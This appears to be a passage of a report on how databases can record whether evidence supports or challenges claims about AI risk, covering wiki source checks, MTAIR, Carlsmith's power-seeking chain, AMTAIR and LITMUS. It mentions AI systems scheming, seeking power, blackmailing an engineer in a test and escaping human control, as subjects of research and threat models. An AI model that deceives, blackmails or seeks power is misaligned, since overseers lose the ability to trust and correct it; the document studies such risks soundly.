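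On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When one success in several tries was enough, they scored 100%. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, their average fell to 85.8%. The best of them, which *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. The lowest score on this measure among a dozen representative models was 18.6%.

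| Claim about the five best models | Direction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| They can answer simple questions like these | Supports, strongly | 100% when one success was enough |
| They usually answer such questions correctly | Supports, strongly | 96–98% on a single try |
| They answer such questions correctly every time | Challenges, strongly | 80.5–92.4% when every answer had to be right |
| They are unreliable on one in seven of the simple tasks that people give them | Almost no bearing | The researchers selected questions that models get wrong |

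Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. They also required that a failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it makes the questions unrepresentative of everyday use. The last row is therefore a mistake, though an easy one to make because 85.8% is close to six in seven. Of the remaining errors, 73% involved visual perception, so the results are also less relevant to someone who gives a model only text.

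Someone who checks all of a model's answers may only need to know that it can do the task, while someone who connects it to hospital equipment needs to know that it will do so every time. A success rate of one in four on a dangerous task can still support the claim that a model is dangerous, because an attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one success.

A tracker would normally store one figure from this study, and the choice of figure would determine which claim the study appears to support. Storing all three figures, each with its own link to a claim, would avoid this.

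### A wiki that checks its own statements

The Longterm Wiki comes closer to using real support links. A language model compares each of the wiki's factual records with one or more outside sources and chooses one of five labels: confirmed, partial, contradicted, outdated or unverifiable. The result includes the date, the model's name, a short explanation and a confidence percentage.

Longterm Wiki's *Source Check* (2026) shows a record about a fellowship on AI policy. According to the record, 29 fellows were chosen from more than 5,600 applicants in 2025. It also lists the dates, the location, the payments to fellows and where former fellows now work. The source, a page with profiles of the fellows, confirms the number 29 but doesn't mention the rest. The model labelled the record "partial" with 75% confidence.

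The page doesn't explain what the 75% measures. It could be confidence in the label, but the written explanation leaves hardly any doubt that "partial" is correct, so one would expect a higher number. It could also be the probability that the whole record is true, which would depend on facts that the source doesn't cover. Readers need the written explanation to understand the result, and a program that sorts records by confidence can't use that explanation.

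"Partial" is a poor label for this record because it contains about ten claims. If the wiki split them up, it could mark the number of fellows as confirmed and the others as unverifiable from this source. Anyone looking for evidence about the number of applicants would then see at once that there is none.

Longterm Wiki also publishes totals. The table compares two versions of its *All Source Checks* dashboard, one from around the start of April 2026 and one from May. The dashboard doesn't list the number of partial records, but it can be worked out by subtraction.

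| | April | May |
|---|---|---|
| Records checked | 12,300 | 10,239 |
| Confirmed | 8,618 (70%) | 7,562 (74%) |
| Partial | 2,045 | 1,194 |
| Contradicted | 384 | 141 |
| Outdated | 22 | 28 |
| Unverifiable | 1,231 | 1,314 |
| "Accuracy rate" | 96% | 98% |

In May, the dashboard showed 74% of records as confirmed and an accuracy rate of 98%. The figures differ because the accuracy rate excludes the 2,508 partial and unverifiable records, about a quarter of the total. It is the number of confirmed records divided by the number that are confirmed, contradicted or outdated, which for May is 7,562 / 7,731, or 97.8%.

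Even if the language model made no mistakes, the true accuracy could range from 74%, if every omitted record contains an error, to just over 98%, if none does. The published rate is almost at the top of this range. The site prints the formula under the number, but people will remember "98% accurate". A plainer description would be "74% confirmed, 2% wrong or outdated, 24% unsettled".

The rise from 96% to 98% is also hard to interpret. Contradicted records fell by 243, possibly because editors corrected them. But the total also fell by about 2,000, and deleting a false record improves the rate just as much as correcting it.

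"Unverifiable" also covers different situations. In May it included 265 records with dead links, up from 38 in April. These records have in effect not been assessed yet, unlike those whose source loads but doesn't mention the fact. The dashboard sensibly counts dead links separately, because an editor can often fix them by finding a copy of the page.

Many of the checked records are simple facts, such as a company's revenue, a researcher's year of birth or an office's location. A high accuracy rate for these doesn't show that the wiki's broader statements about AI risk are accurate. For whole pages, the wiki instead gives a quality rating out of 100, which Longterm Wiki's *Knowledge Base* defines as how well-developed and accurate the content is. These are separate qualities, since a long and thorough page can be wrong.

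In February 2026, the page on scheming (an AI system strategically deceiving people during its training) had a rating of 74. Its summary stated that researchers had observed such behaviour in all major frontier models. The 74 is a rating of the page and doesn't measure the evidence for any one sentence, though a reader could easily mistake it for the probability that this statement is true.

### How expert reports word their confidence

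Large scientific reviews, like wikis, have to sum up many sources in a sentence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, has a standard vocabulary for this. Its authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They use these ratings to help set an overall level of confidence, from very low to very high. Where they can estimate a probability, they use a separate scale, on which "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%.

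Like subjective logic, the IPCC's separate ratings distinguish a lack of evidence from conflicting evidence, but the IPCC's words are easier to apply when there is nothing to count.

The International AI Safety Report is a comparable review of research on advanced AI, written by a large international group of experts. Its 2025 edition says that experts disagree about the risk of people losing control of AI within the next several years. Some consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and others consider it modestly likely but worth attention because the harm could be severe.

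In the IPCC's terms, this is low agreement. The description doesn't indicate how much evidence there is, so readers can't tell whether the experts disagree because studies conflict or because there are few studies. Adding "limited evidence" or "robust evidence" would help readers distinguish the two cases. New experiments would probably help more where there are few studies.

These ratings, like a claim's overall probability, should be recorded for the claim and not for each support link. They also don't replace label confidence, because curators could agree that the evidence on a claim is limited but still be unsure whether the one available study supports it.

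## Case studies: mapping the argument about AI catastrophe

Experts disagree about whether people could lose control of advanced AI, and several projects have tried to find out why by drawing the argument as a network. The arrows in these networks don't mean the same thing as support links, although they look similar. The people who drew the networks found it much easier to agree on the arrows than on the numbers.

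### MTAIR's arrows

Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) grew out of Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's 2019 diagram of disputed points. *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (Davidmanheim, 2021) introduces a larger map and a plan to turn it into software that can use probabilities. Most nodes in the map are hypotheses or disputed questions, such as whether AI systems will try to modify themselves. Others contain smaller maps on subjects like progress in computer hardware. Chains of arrows lead to a few nodes that represent catastrophes.

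An arrow from A to B means that information about A changes the probability of B, though A doesn't have to cause B. This is close to the probability account of support, except that the arrow doesn't show whether A makes B more or less probable. An arrow from "AI research speeds up" to "catastrophe" would look the same as one from "a safety method works". Without numbers, the map records only that two statements are related. Adding probabilities would show whether one supports or challenges the other.

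The team planned to get the probabilities from experts, and users could replace them with their own. The software would then simulate the future many times, using them to draw each outcome at random, and count how often a catastrophe occurred.

Before asking experts for probabilities, the team had to find out whether the experts used terms in the same way. A forecast of when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive is of little use if experts define it differently or reject the concept. The team therefore designed an exercise in which experts sort cards with technical terms into groups and explain their choices. At the time of writing, the team had tried it only among themselves and hadn't worked out how to summarise the results. They also wanted the model to allow for "meta-uncertainty", such as the chance that long-term forecasts are unreliable in general or that the map is wrong.

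The summary report *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes an initial version of the project's software that can take probability estimates. MTAIR showed that a team can map the debate about AI catastrophe in detail, and that a large part of the work is agreeing on what the map's nodes mean.

### Carlsmith's chain of probabilities

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took a simpler approach in a report called *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* It splits one route to catastrophe into six steps:

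1. It becomes feasible to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their strategic situation.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look useful.
4. Some of the power-seeking systems go into use and do enormous damage.
5. People fail to stop them, and humanity permanently loses control.
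6. This loss of control destroys most of humanity's potential.

Each step gets a probability on the assumption that all the earlier steps have happened, and multiplying the six gives the probability of the whole chain. For example, six steps at 60% each give 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. Carlsmith's own estimates gave about 5% by 2070.

Members of MTAIR later turned the chain into an interactive model with a slider for each step. It includes estimates from experts who had reviewed Carlsmith's report, and the median reviewer's figures imply a risk of about 9%. The model shows no result for a few reviewers because they were reluctant to accept the six steps. Users can also give weight to broader considerations, such as how often past predictions of disaster came true.

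A common objection is that multiplying single numbers hides how uncertain they are and whether they depend on each other. The table shows what happens to a chain of six steps whose probabilities average 60% but could be 30% or 90%.

| What the six probabilities could be | Mean risk | Median risk |
|---|---|---|
| All exactly 60% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Each 30% or 90%, independently of the others | 4.7% | 2.0% |
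| All 30% or all 90% | 26.6% | None: the risk is either 0.07% or 53% |

In the second row, uncertainty lowers the median but leaves the mean unchanged. The modellers saw the same effect when they added uncertainty to Carlsmith's estimates. The median fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly moved. They concluded that the drop in risk was an illusion and that decisions should rest on the mean, because with the median, knowing less about AI would make the world look safer.

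Dependence between the steps causes a larger error. The last row could describe a world in which all six steps depend on how well governments handle dangerous technology. If the first step happens, that suggests governments are handling it badly, so the second step becomes 75% likely instead of 60%, and by the sixth step the figure is about 90%. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the correct 26.6%. The method therefore works if people assume that all the earlier steps have happened, but someone who considers each step separately could put the risk at 4.7%. The interactive model treats uncertainty about each step as independent, although the modellers thought this was probably wrong.

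The estimate also depends on which steps are chosen. A pessimist could list six things that all have to go *right*, give each a 60% chance, and arrive at a 95% risk of catastrophe. Carlsmith's chain also covers only one route to catastrophe. Participants in a workshop on the model noticed that a step involving about a trillion dollars of damage didn't fit a quiet takeover through manipulation and economic pressure. They also wanted to split the third step, because it combines the question of how hard it is to build safe systems with the question of how likely people are to build unsafe ones. A curator linking a study to that step would have the same difficulty, since the study might bear on only one of the two questions.

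According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), there are still few methods for assigning probabilities to catastrophe scenarios or comparing their importance, and most work expresses uncertainty through narrative or by exploring several scenarios.

The chain is still useful to a database because it shows which claim a piece of evidence bears on. If a model blackmails an engineer in a test, that bears on whether AI systems seek power, but hardly at all on whether people could stop them. A link from the test directly to "AI will cause a catastrophe" would not show this difference. But the chain contains no support links, because its steps are all claims and Carlsmith gives the evidence for them in prose.

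### AMTAIR: from text to network

*Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a master's thesis (Meyer, 2025), estimates in its chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations* that turning each argument into a model by hand took the MTAIR team 200 to 400 hours of expert time. The thesis presents AMTAIR, a system that uses language models to do this work.

AMTAIR has a language model outline what influences what and then add probabilities. Ordinary software turns the result into an interactive Bayesian network. The chapter *AMTAIR* demonstrates this on a short passage. In the passage, developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities, will "likely" lead to AI that rapidly improves itself. The resulting systems could seek resources and try to preserve themselves, which would threaten humanity's existence unless someone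 has solved alignment.

The outline has four nodes, shown here without their descriptions:

```
[Existential_Risk]
 + [Power_Seeking_Behavior]
   + [Intelligence_Explosion]
     + [AGI_Development]
```

Each indented node influences the one above it. The probabilities for the top node, in simplified notation, are:

```
[Existential_Risk]
  probability:                        0.10
  if there is power-seeking:          0.65
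  if there is no power-seeking:       0.001
```

In the finished network, the arrows run from cause to effect:

```
AGI development → intelligence explosion → power-seeking → existential risk
```

The outline has no node for alignment, although the passage makes the danger depend on whether alignment has been solved. The passage contains no numbers, so the language model estimated the outline's probabilities, as AMTAIR instructs it to do. For Carlsmith's report, the model used the author's figures where it could and made up plausible ones elsewhere. The format has no field to distinguish the two, so a reader could easily attribute the 0.65 to the author when it was the model's guess.

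The outline format also no longer distinguishes support from opposition. Meyer adapted it from Argdown, a notation in which a plus sign marks a reason for a claim and a minus sign marks a reason against it. In AMTAIR the plus sign marks an influence of any kind. In one of the thesis's examples, rain lowers the probability that a garden sprinkler is on from 40% to 1%, yet the outline lists rain under the sprinkler with a plus sign. Someone who knew Argdown would read this as "rain supports the claim that the sprinkler is on".

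Meyer remarks in the *Discussion* chapter that when the system can't tell whether one claim supports another or is merely related to it, the original text is often ambiguous. This is plausible, and it would make the system's uncertainty worth recording, because a curator could go back to the passage or ask its author instead of trying a better language model. But Meyer gives no count of such cases, and a model can also be uncertain about a clear sentence. AMTAIR's format can't record this uncertainty, because an arrow is either in the outline or not. Meyer suggests extracting the same text several times to find ambiguities. If the database kept all the versions, readers could see which arrows appeared in only some of them.

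### Causes and evidence

AMTAIR's instructions cover only causes and provide only one kind of arrow. Writers on AI risk also give evidence, as in "models have blackmailed people in tests, so they will probably seek power when companies use them". The tests don't cause the power-seeking, but a language model that follows AMTAIR's instructions has to either leave them out or enter them as a cause. As a result, "A causes B" and "A is evidence for B" can end up as the same arrow. MTAIR's arrows explicitly cover both, since they stand for any flow of information.

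The difference matters when someone uses the network to choose a policy, which is one of AMTAIR's intended uses. The user predicts a policy's effect by setting a node to a new value and following the arrows forward from it.

In the earlier Sift example, the reader starts out 50% confident that Sift is biased, and testers report bias 60% of the time if it is and 20% of the time if it isn't. The arrow should run from the bias to the report, because the bias affects what the testers find. If a curator reverses the arrow but chooses suitable numbers, both networks give the same answers when the reader learns what honest testers reported. Now suppose the employer bribes the testers to report no bias regardless of what they find.

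| Situation | Probability of bias, arrow from bias to report | Probability of bias, arrow from report to bias |
|---|---|---|
| Honest testers report bias | 75% | 75% |
| Honest testers report no bias | 33% | 33% |
| The employer bribes the testers to report no bias | 50% | 33% |

The reversed network predicts that the bribe will make Sift less likely to be biased. By the same reasoning, a government could reduce the danger from AI by banning safety tests. Checking the network against honest reports wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the first two rows match.

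With the correct arrows, a curator also needs fewer conditional probabilities. Ten separate tests of Sift would require 20, two for each test, instead of the 1,024 required for a node with ten arrows pointing to it.

A support link avoids the problem if it means only that the evidence changes the probability of the claim. A database that also records causes should give them their own type of link. Software that builds a network can then draw an arrow from cause to effect for each causal link, and usually from the claim to the evidence for each support link.

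### What Meyer tested

Meyer reports that in the system's first attempt, about half the nodes were subtly wrong, several arrows pointed backwards, and repeated runs produced different structures. Meyer says that separating the outline from the probabilities helped. The thesis mixes results with expectations, sometimes in the same paragraph, so it helps to list them separately.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
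| People agree on the structure of an argument more than on its probabilities | Two people converted one paper by hand |
| AMTAIR is much faster than people | It took under two minutes on that paper, and the people took four to six hours each |
| AMTAIR finds the same main structure as people do | A comparison on Carlsmith's report, without a score |
| An outline that is 70–80% accurate would be useful | Expectation |
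| AMTAIR can handle contradictory or deceptive texts | Meyer proposes tests but reports none |
| Safety certification could cut the risk from about 5% to 1.2% | A worked example that assumes certification is effective |

Johannes Meyer and Jelena Meyer independently mapped a paper about how present and near-term AI could contribute to existential risk. Their structures were very similar, but some of their probabilities differed by up to 30 percentage points. The paper stated, for instance, that AI "may intensify cyber warfare", and Meyer considers anything from 40% to 70% a reasonable reading of such a phrase. Two readers and one paper are too few to establish how often people agree, but the result suggests that a database should keep the author's words beside any number that someone derives from them.

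Some errors are visible without any comparison. In an excerpt from the Carlsmith network, humanity has a 20.8% chance of losing control, and a catastrophe is 95% likely if that happens and impossible if it doesn't. The chance of a catastrophe should therefore be 0.208 × 0.95, or about 20%, but the excerpt gives 5%. In the garden example, it rains 20% of the time, so the sprinkler should be on 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 40% = 32.2% of the time. The table gives 44.8% for the sprinkler and 32.2% for wet grass, which should be about 45%, so the two figures seem to be swapped. Meyer describes these values as coherent, and each pair of "true" and "false" probabilities does add up to 1, but that check doesn't compare one node with another.

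The language models were GPT-4 and Claude. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes in reading the text, but the network would still have only one kind of arrow and nowhere to record a doubt. Even a perfect copy of Carlsmith's argument would show what Carlsmith believes, which may not be true. Meyer mentions that users had sudden insights while exploring the network, but didn't compare these users with people who had only read the report.

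### A competition for layered records

The Future of Life Foundation (FLF) held a competition in 2026 for methods of using AI to build trustworthy collections of evidence. FLF suggested dividing the work into three layers. *Ingestion* means turning a mass of sources into organised material, *structure* means recording how the claims relate to each other, and *assessment* means judging what to believe or investigate next. The aim was to produce records that others could check, reuse and extend.

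Entrants had three test cases, none of them about AI: where COVID-19 came from, whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole, and whether eggs are healthy. The COVID-19 question is bitterly disputed. The black hole question is almost settled, but the answer rests on a great deal of physics. The egg question is so vague that entrants first had to decide what to ask.

The COVID-19 case shows how badly calculations can go wrong even when people use the same evidence. In a $100,000 debate in 2024, two people argued for more than 15 hours, and both judges decided that the virus had come from animals. FLF notes that six Bayesian analyses of the same evidence differed by 23 orders of magnitude, a factor of 10²³. Small disagreements can multiply into such a gap. For example, two analysts will end up that far apart if their likelihood ratios differ by a factor of ten, in the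 same direction, on each of 23 independent items. A list of the individual ratios would let readers find the items responsible, which they can't do from the final probabilities.

On 1 October 2026, FLF announced awards of more than $200,000. The judges looked for entries that would help someone reason about a case, work on new subjects and allow people to build on each other's work. A prize is therefore evidence that the judges found a method promising, but it doesn't measure how many links the method gets right.

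Separate layers would let a reader reject someone's conclusion and keep the organised evidence. Support links belong to the structure layer because they connect evidence to claims, but deciding whether an item supports or challenges a claim is already an assessment. The structure layer therefore also needs to record the curator's name, reasons and confidence in each label.

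## Labelling studies: how well people and language models judge direction

A support link is only useful if its direction is right. Researchers measure how reliably people judge direction by giving several people the same claim and evidence and comparing their labels. They test language models in much the same way, usually treating human labels as the correct answers.

### How often people agree

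The simplest measure of annotator agreement is the share of items on which two people choose the same label, but it can be misleadingly high. Suppose Patel and a second curator each read the same 100 documents about Sift, the fictional hiring program, and each label ten "supports" and the rest "neither". They agree on 90 documents, but they both chose "supports" for only five. Each curator therefore chose "neither" for half of the documents that the other labelled "supports".

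If they had handed out their labels at random, at the same rates, they would still have agreed on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the documents. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

Correcting agreement rates for chance can reverse a comparison. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines how language models change authors' claims when they revise scientific papers. Two PhD students judged whether the papers supported the claims, and they agreed 84% of the time. In another part of the study, two language models looked for sentences with unfounded qualifications and agreed 97% of the time. Yet kappa was 0.78 for the students and only 0.66 for the models. Few sentences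 had such a qualification, so the models would have agreed about 92% of the time by chance.

Walden and colleagues found lower agreement in the study of Wikipedia biographies described earlier. Three of the researchers wrote the instructions together and then tried them on 160 claims, with two people scoring each claim. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.54 on Krippendorff's alpha. The labellers also had to pick up to three sentences as evidence, and they often picked different ones, so some of their scores may have differed because they were scoring different evidence.

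The language model GPT-4o-mini then labelled the full collection. For about 27% of the claims in the main text of articles, it found no support in the cited sources that anyone can open. Adding the model's labels for the 160 trial claims to the human ones raised alpha to 0.65, and Walden and colleagues conclude that the model agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. But they had repeatedly revised the model's instructions to maximise agreement on those same claims, so its agreement on new claims is probably lower.

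### Datasets with one right answer

Most tests of automatic labelling derive from FEVER, a 2018 collection of claims to check against Wikipedia. Each claim has the label "supports", "refutes" or "not enough information". SciFact applied this scheme to science in 2020 by pairing expert-written claims with abstracts of research papers. "Not enough information" has the same weakness as "neutral", since it can cover both irrelevant and inconclusive evidence.

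Contradictions in these datasets are simpler than those between real studies. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, point out that refuted claims in such datasets are typically made by altering true statements. Changing "1515" to "1492" produces a clear contradiction, but real studies that disagree have usually measured slightly different things.

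The labels in these datasets also depend on the sources agreeing. Semnani and colleagues examined FEVEROUS, a dataset related to FEVER that also uses Wikipedia's tables, and found that other Wikipedia content contradicted 7.3% of the claims labelled "supports". One claim stated that the first Duke of Châtellerault received the title in 1492. A Wikipedia table gives the same date, but the text of the same article gives 1515, and 1492 was the year of his birth. The label "supports" is correct for the table but wrong for the text, which is another reason to attach the label to the link between the claim and its source instead of to the claim itself.

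### Careless mistakes and real ambiguity

When two people choose different labels, one of them may have misread the evidence, or the evidence may allow both readings. A second look usually fixes a misreading, but if both readings are reasonable, somebody has to reword the claim or record the disagreement.

When many people label the same item, a few careless answers hardly matter and a real split is easy to see. ChaosNLI, a dataset that Nie, Zhou and Bansal published in 2020, has 100 labels for each of more than 4,600 short language puzzles. Most of them ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The language models of the time were nearly perfect on the items where people agreed, but barely better than guessing where people were divided.

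AmbiFC, by Glockner and colleagues, did something similar for about 10,000 claims based on questions that people wanted answered. Disagreement among annotators was strongly associated with claims that left something unspecified and with evidence that made a claim probable without proving it. Both are common in AI risk, as with the earlier claim about alignment training.

Hardly any database has the resources to collect 100 labels for each link, but there are less demanding checks. Liao and colleagues tested the language model they used as a labeller by planting 441 sentences of known types in real paragraphs. The model flagged 97% of the planted unfounded qualifications and wrongly flagged 6% of the other planted sentences. A curator who fails on planted items like these is being careless or hasn't understood the instructions.

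In a separate task, Liao and colleagues had a model classify what a revision had done to each of 762 claims, and then do it again. Its second set of labels matched the first for 87% of the claims, while labels from another company's model matched that first set for only 73%. Differences in standards between labellers can't explain the 13% of claims that the same model labelled differently the second time. Most of the disagreements between the two models were about whether a revision had "weakened" or "retracted" a claim, so defining those terms more clearly might prevent many of them.

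When labellers still disagree, a database can store either the majority label alone or the number of votes for each label. The table shows what each option would record in three situations with ten labellers.

| Situation | Majority label | Spread of votes |
|---|---|---|
| All ten are certain that the evidence supports the claim | Supports | 10 to 0 |
| Six are certain that it supports the claim and four are certain that it challenges it | Supports | 6 to 4 |
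| All ten think it probably supports the claim, but are only 60% sure | Supports | 10 to 0 |

The majority label is the same in all three cases. The spread shows the split in the second row, but it can't distinguish the first row from the third. Telling those two apart requires each labeller to record label confidence as well.

A small number of votes can also mislead. If 60% of experts would choose "supports" and 40% "challenges", three experts picked at random will all agree 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³). A unanimous vote of three is therefore only modest evidence that the direction is clear. When a single curator judges each link, there is no spread of votes to store, so the curator's confidence in the label is the only record of doubt.

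### LITMUS and the risks of particular uses

The studies so far concern facts about people, events or research results. Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *LITMUS*, describe a system from IBM that applies similar methods to AI risks. Given a description of how someone plans to use AI, it judges from published evidence whether a certain risk applies. It works in five steps:

1. It combines the description with one of the 24 categories in MIT's catalogue of AI risks. The result is a claim such as "unfair discrimination is a risk in voice commands for cars".
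2. A language model splits this into smaller claims, each about one part of the planned use, and rewords them so that each makes sense on its own.
3. The system searches Google for passages about each small claim. It accepts research papers, policy documents and industry articles, without checking how reliable they are.
4. It labels the passages as supporting or refuting the small claims, and uses a network of probabilities to calculate how likely each small claim is to be true.
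5. If it finds more than half of the small claims supported, the verdict is "supporting". Otherwise the verdict is "contradicting".

The output is a "risk card" that lists the evidence. One sample card covers software that analyses data to run vehicle fleets more efficiently, and the risk is exposure to toxic content. The card gives a probability of 0.98, and its evidence is a sentence stating that AI training data from public websites probably contains toxic content. But that sentence would apply equally well to almost any AI system trained on web pages, and fleet software might never show anyone toxic text.

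#### The test

The team tested LITMUS on cases in which a risk applied and cases in which it didn't. For the first kind, they had a language model rewrite each of 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database as a plan for using AI, leaving out the harm. No database lists risks that *don't* apply, so they had ChatGPT write five cases for each of the 24 categories, 120 in all. One pairs unfair discrimination with a system that lets a car change lanes only when its sensors report safe distances and speeds.

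The team ran every case twice, once with the claim that the risk applies and once with the claim that it doesn't. They compared LITMUS with GPT-OSS-120B, a language model that answered without searching. The accuracy figures below are calculated from the counts.

| Claim tested | System | Real risks found | Real risks missed | False alarms | Correctly ruled out | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
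| "X is a risk" | GPT-OSS-120B | 199 | 1 | 32 | 88 | 90% | 0.92 |
| "X is a risk" | LITMUS | 196 | 4 | 33 | 87 | 88% | 0.91 |
| "X is not a risk" | GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 0 | 55 | 65 | 83% | 0.87 |
| "X is not a risk" | LITMUS | 177 | 23 | 11 | 109 | 89% | 0.91 |

The 94% accuracy that Tirupathi and colleagues give for the last row doesn't match their own counts. The F1 score again combines correctness with completeness. A system that always answered "risk" would have an accuracy of 63% and an F1 score of 0.77.

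With the usual wording, searching for evidence made LITMUS no more accurate than a model that answered without searching, but with the negative wording LITMUS did better. Changing the wording altered many of LITMUS's individual verdicts, although its overall accuracy was steady and the paper concludes that it isn't sensitive to how the claim is worded. With the negative wording, LITMUS found 19 fewer real risks and raised 22 fewer false alarms, so at least 41 of its 320 verdicts changed. At least 24 of GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts changed too. LITMUS seems to lean towards accepting whichever claim it is given, so it would help to run such a system with both wordings and treat a changed verdict as a sign of doubt.

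LITMUS's clearest advantage is that its sources exist. The LITMUS team checked 75 citations from GPT-OSS-120B, and fewer than one in five had the right author, year, place of publication and link.

The test was probably easier than real use. Nobody seems to have checked ChatGPT's 120 cases, and pairings as remote as lane changes and discrimination are easier to rule out than the borderline risks a company would want help with. LITMUS also searches the live web, where it could find news reports about the incidents the team had disguised.

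#### What the experts thought

Three experts then looked at 50 of LITMUS's records. Each record has a small claim, a passage and LITMUS's label for how they relate, either "entailment" (the passage supports the claim) or "contradiction". The experts answered three questions about each record, and could also answer "unclear".

| Question | Average agreement between two experts | Unanimous votes | 2–1 votes | Majority matched LITMUS |
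|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the small claim fit the planned use? | 87% | 40 | 10 | 49 of 50 |
| Is the passage relevant to it? | 67% | 27 | 20 | 38 of 47 |
| Is "entailment" or "contradiction" right? | 62% | 22 | 27 | 42 of 49 |

In the last row, LITMUS matched the majority 86% of the time, and Tirupathi and colleagues describe its overall performance as comparable to that of expert reviewers. But more than half of the majorities (27 of 49) were two votes to one, so one expert changing their vote could have overturned any of those 27. The experts also saw LITMUS's label before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to accept it.

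One sample record shows why experts might disagree. The planned use is helping employees understand complex topics quickly, and the passage is about how AI infrastructure can harm the environment. LITMUS labelled this "entailment". An expert could accept that label because this use also needs AI infrastructure, or object that the passage isn't about helping employees. Tirupathi and colleagues accept that well-informed experts can legitimately disagree about whether a risk applies, because the answer depends partly on which harms they think matter. If so, the 2–1 votes are worth publishing, along with each expert's reasons.

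#### "Undecided" counted as "contradicted"

LITMUS marks each small claim as supported, contradicted or undecided, but its overall verdict counts both contradicted and undecided claims against the risk. Suppose a planned use has five small claims, and the search finds support for two and nothing useful about the other three. The verdict is "contradicting", although no source contradicts any of the claims.

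This is most likely to happen with new risks, because few people have written about them. LITMUS found less support for risks from several AI systems interacting than for well-studied risks such as discrimination, and Tirupathi and colleagues attribute this partly to the small literature. They advise users to treat such verdicts as gaps in the evidence. Changing the verdict itself, for example to "2 supported, 0 contradicted, 3 undecided", would be safer, since someone who sees only "contradicting" on a card may never read that advice.

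A "contradicted" label can be wrong even when the papers behind it do count against the risk. Zillow, an American property company, closed its home-buying division because its price predictions were inaccurate. The AI Incident Database lists this as an incident, and the matching risk is a lack of capability or robustness. When LITMUS assessed the disguised version of the incident, a model that forecasts house prices, it found papers about highly accurate price models and labelled the risk "contradicted".

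The papers may well be correct, but they support a different claim, that a model can predict house prices accurately. Researchers would publish successful models whether or not such models sometimes fail in business, so the papers' likelihood ratio for the risk is close to 1. LITMUS should have labelled them "neither". A study would challenge the risk only if it showed that price models stay accurate when a company relies on them to buy houses, including when the market changes.

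### When a search finds nothing

LITMUS treats missing evidence as contradiction because of how it calculates a verdict. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does so on purpose. It tested AI systems on 718 claims, such as "TOI-2267 d is a planet orbiting the star TOI-2267 B", from five expert-maintained databases. The systems could answer "support", "refute" or "uncertain". "Refute" covers both evidence against the claim and a thorough search that finds no evidence for it. "Uncertain" is for relevant evidence that doesn't settle the question.

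They argue that whoever makes a scientific claim has to provide the evidence, so readers shouldn't accept the claim until someone has provided it. They add that "refute" doesn't mean the claim is false. Requiring evidence first is a reasonable rule for deciding what to accept, but a support link describes what the evidence shows. A reader who sees "refuted" will probably think somebody tested the claim and it failed.

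When the correct answer in the test is "refute", it is usually because the experts had rejected the claim for a stated reason or a source had denied it, rather than because a search found nothing. A system that finds nothing and answers "refute" can therefore get the right answer for the wrong reason.

A fact-checking system can also reject many true claims. FIRE, which searches repeatedly, checked 85 claims about unusual states of atomic nuclei, of which 77 were true. It was right about only 8% of the claims and answered "uncertain" for 12%. Since only eight claims were false, it apparently rejected at least 60 true ones. The relevant papers may have been hard to find.

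Systems that searched more agreed with the experts more often. On 406 claims from molecular biology, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the experts 60% of the time when given one abstract they had relied on, and 52% when given five abstracts from a simple search. In both cases it answered "refute" too often. Ai and colleagues' system, ProClaim, keeps searching until a separate program rates the evidence as sufficient. It matched the experts on 73% of all 718 claims, compared with 68% for each of two general-purpose AI agents.

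ProClaim also stores short facts from the papers, each with its source and a label for whether it supports, refutes or is neutral towards the claim. To test whether this record was useful, the researchers gave a language model the same papers in different forms. On 200 claims, the model was right 77% of the time with the labelled facts, 70% with the full texts and 65% with the abstracts. Recorded directions can therefore help a program reach the right conclusion, at least when it doesn't have to search for the papers itself.

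The scoring gives "uncertain" no more credit than a wrong answer, which rewards guessing. In a public database, a wrong direction usually does more harm than an "uncertain" label, because readers have no reason to check it.

### Claims that go further than their evidence

Liao and colleagues used more informative labels than "not enough information" in their study of scientific writing. The last column of the table shows what a curator could do with each label.

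| Label | Meaning | What a curator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The results support the claim as stated | Record the support |
| Overstated | The results support only a weaker or narrower claim | Add the narrower claim and link the results to it |
| Contradicted | The results show that the claim is false | Record the challenge |
| Interpretation | The claim explains a result, and the results neither confirm nor refute the explanation | Look for a study that tests the explanation |

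The two PhD students applied these labels, plus "cannot tell", to 58 claims after reading the full papers. Their agreement was 84%, much higher than the 62% among the LITMUS experts, who had the seemingly simpler choice between entailment and contradiction. More labels don't have to mean more disagreement if each has a clear meaning. Reading whole papers and having to give a reason for every answer may also have helped the students, but the tasks were too different for a strict comparison.

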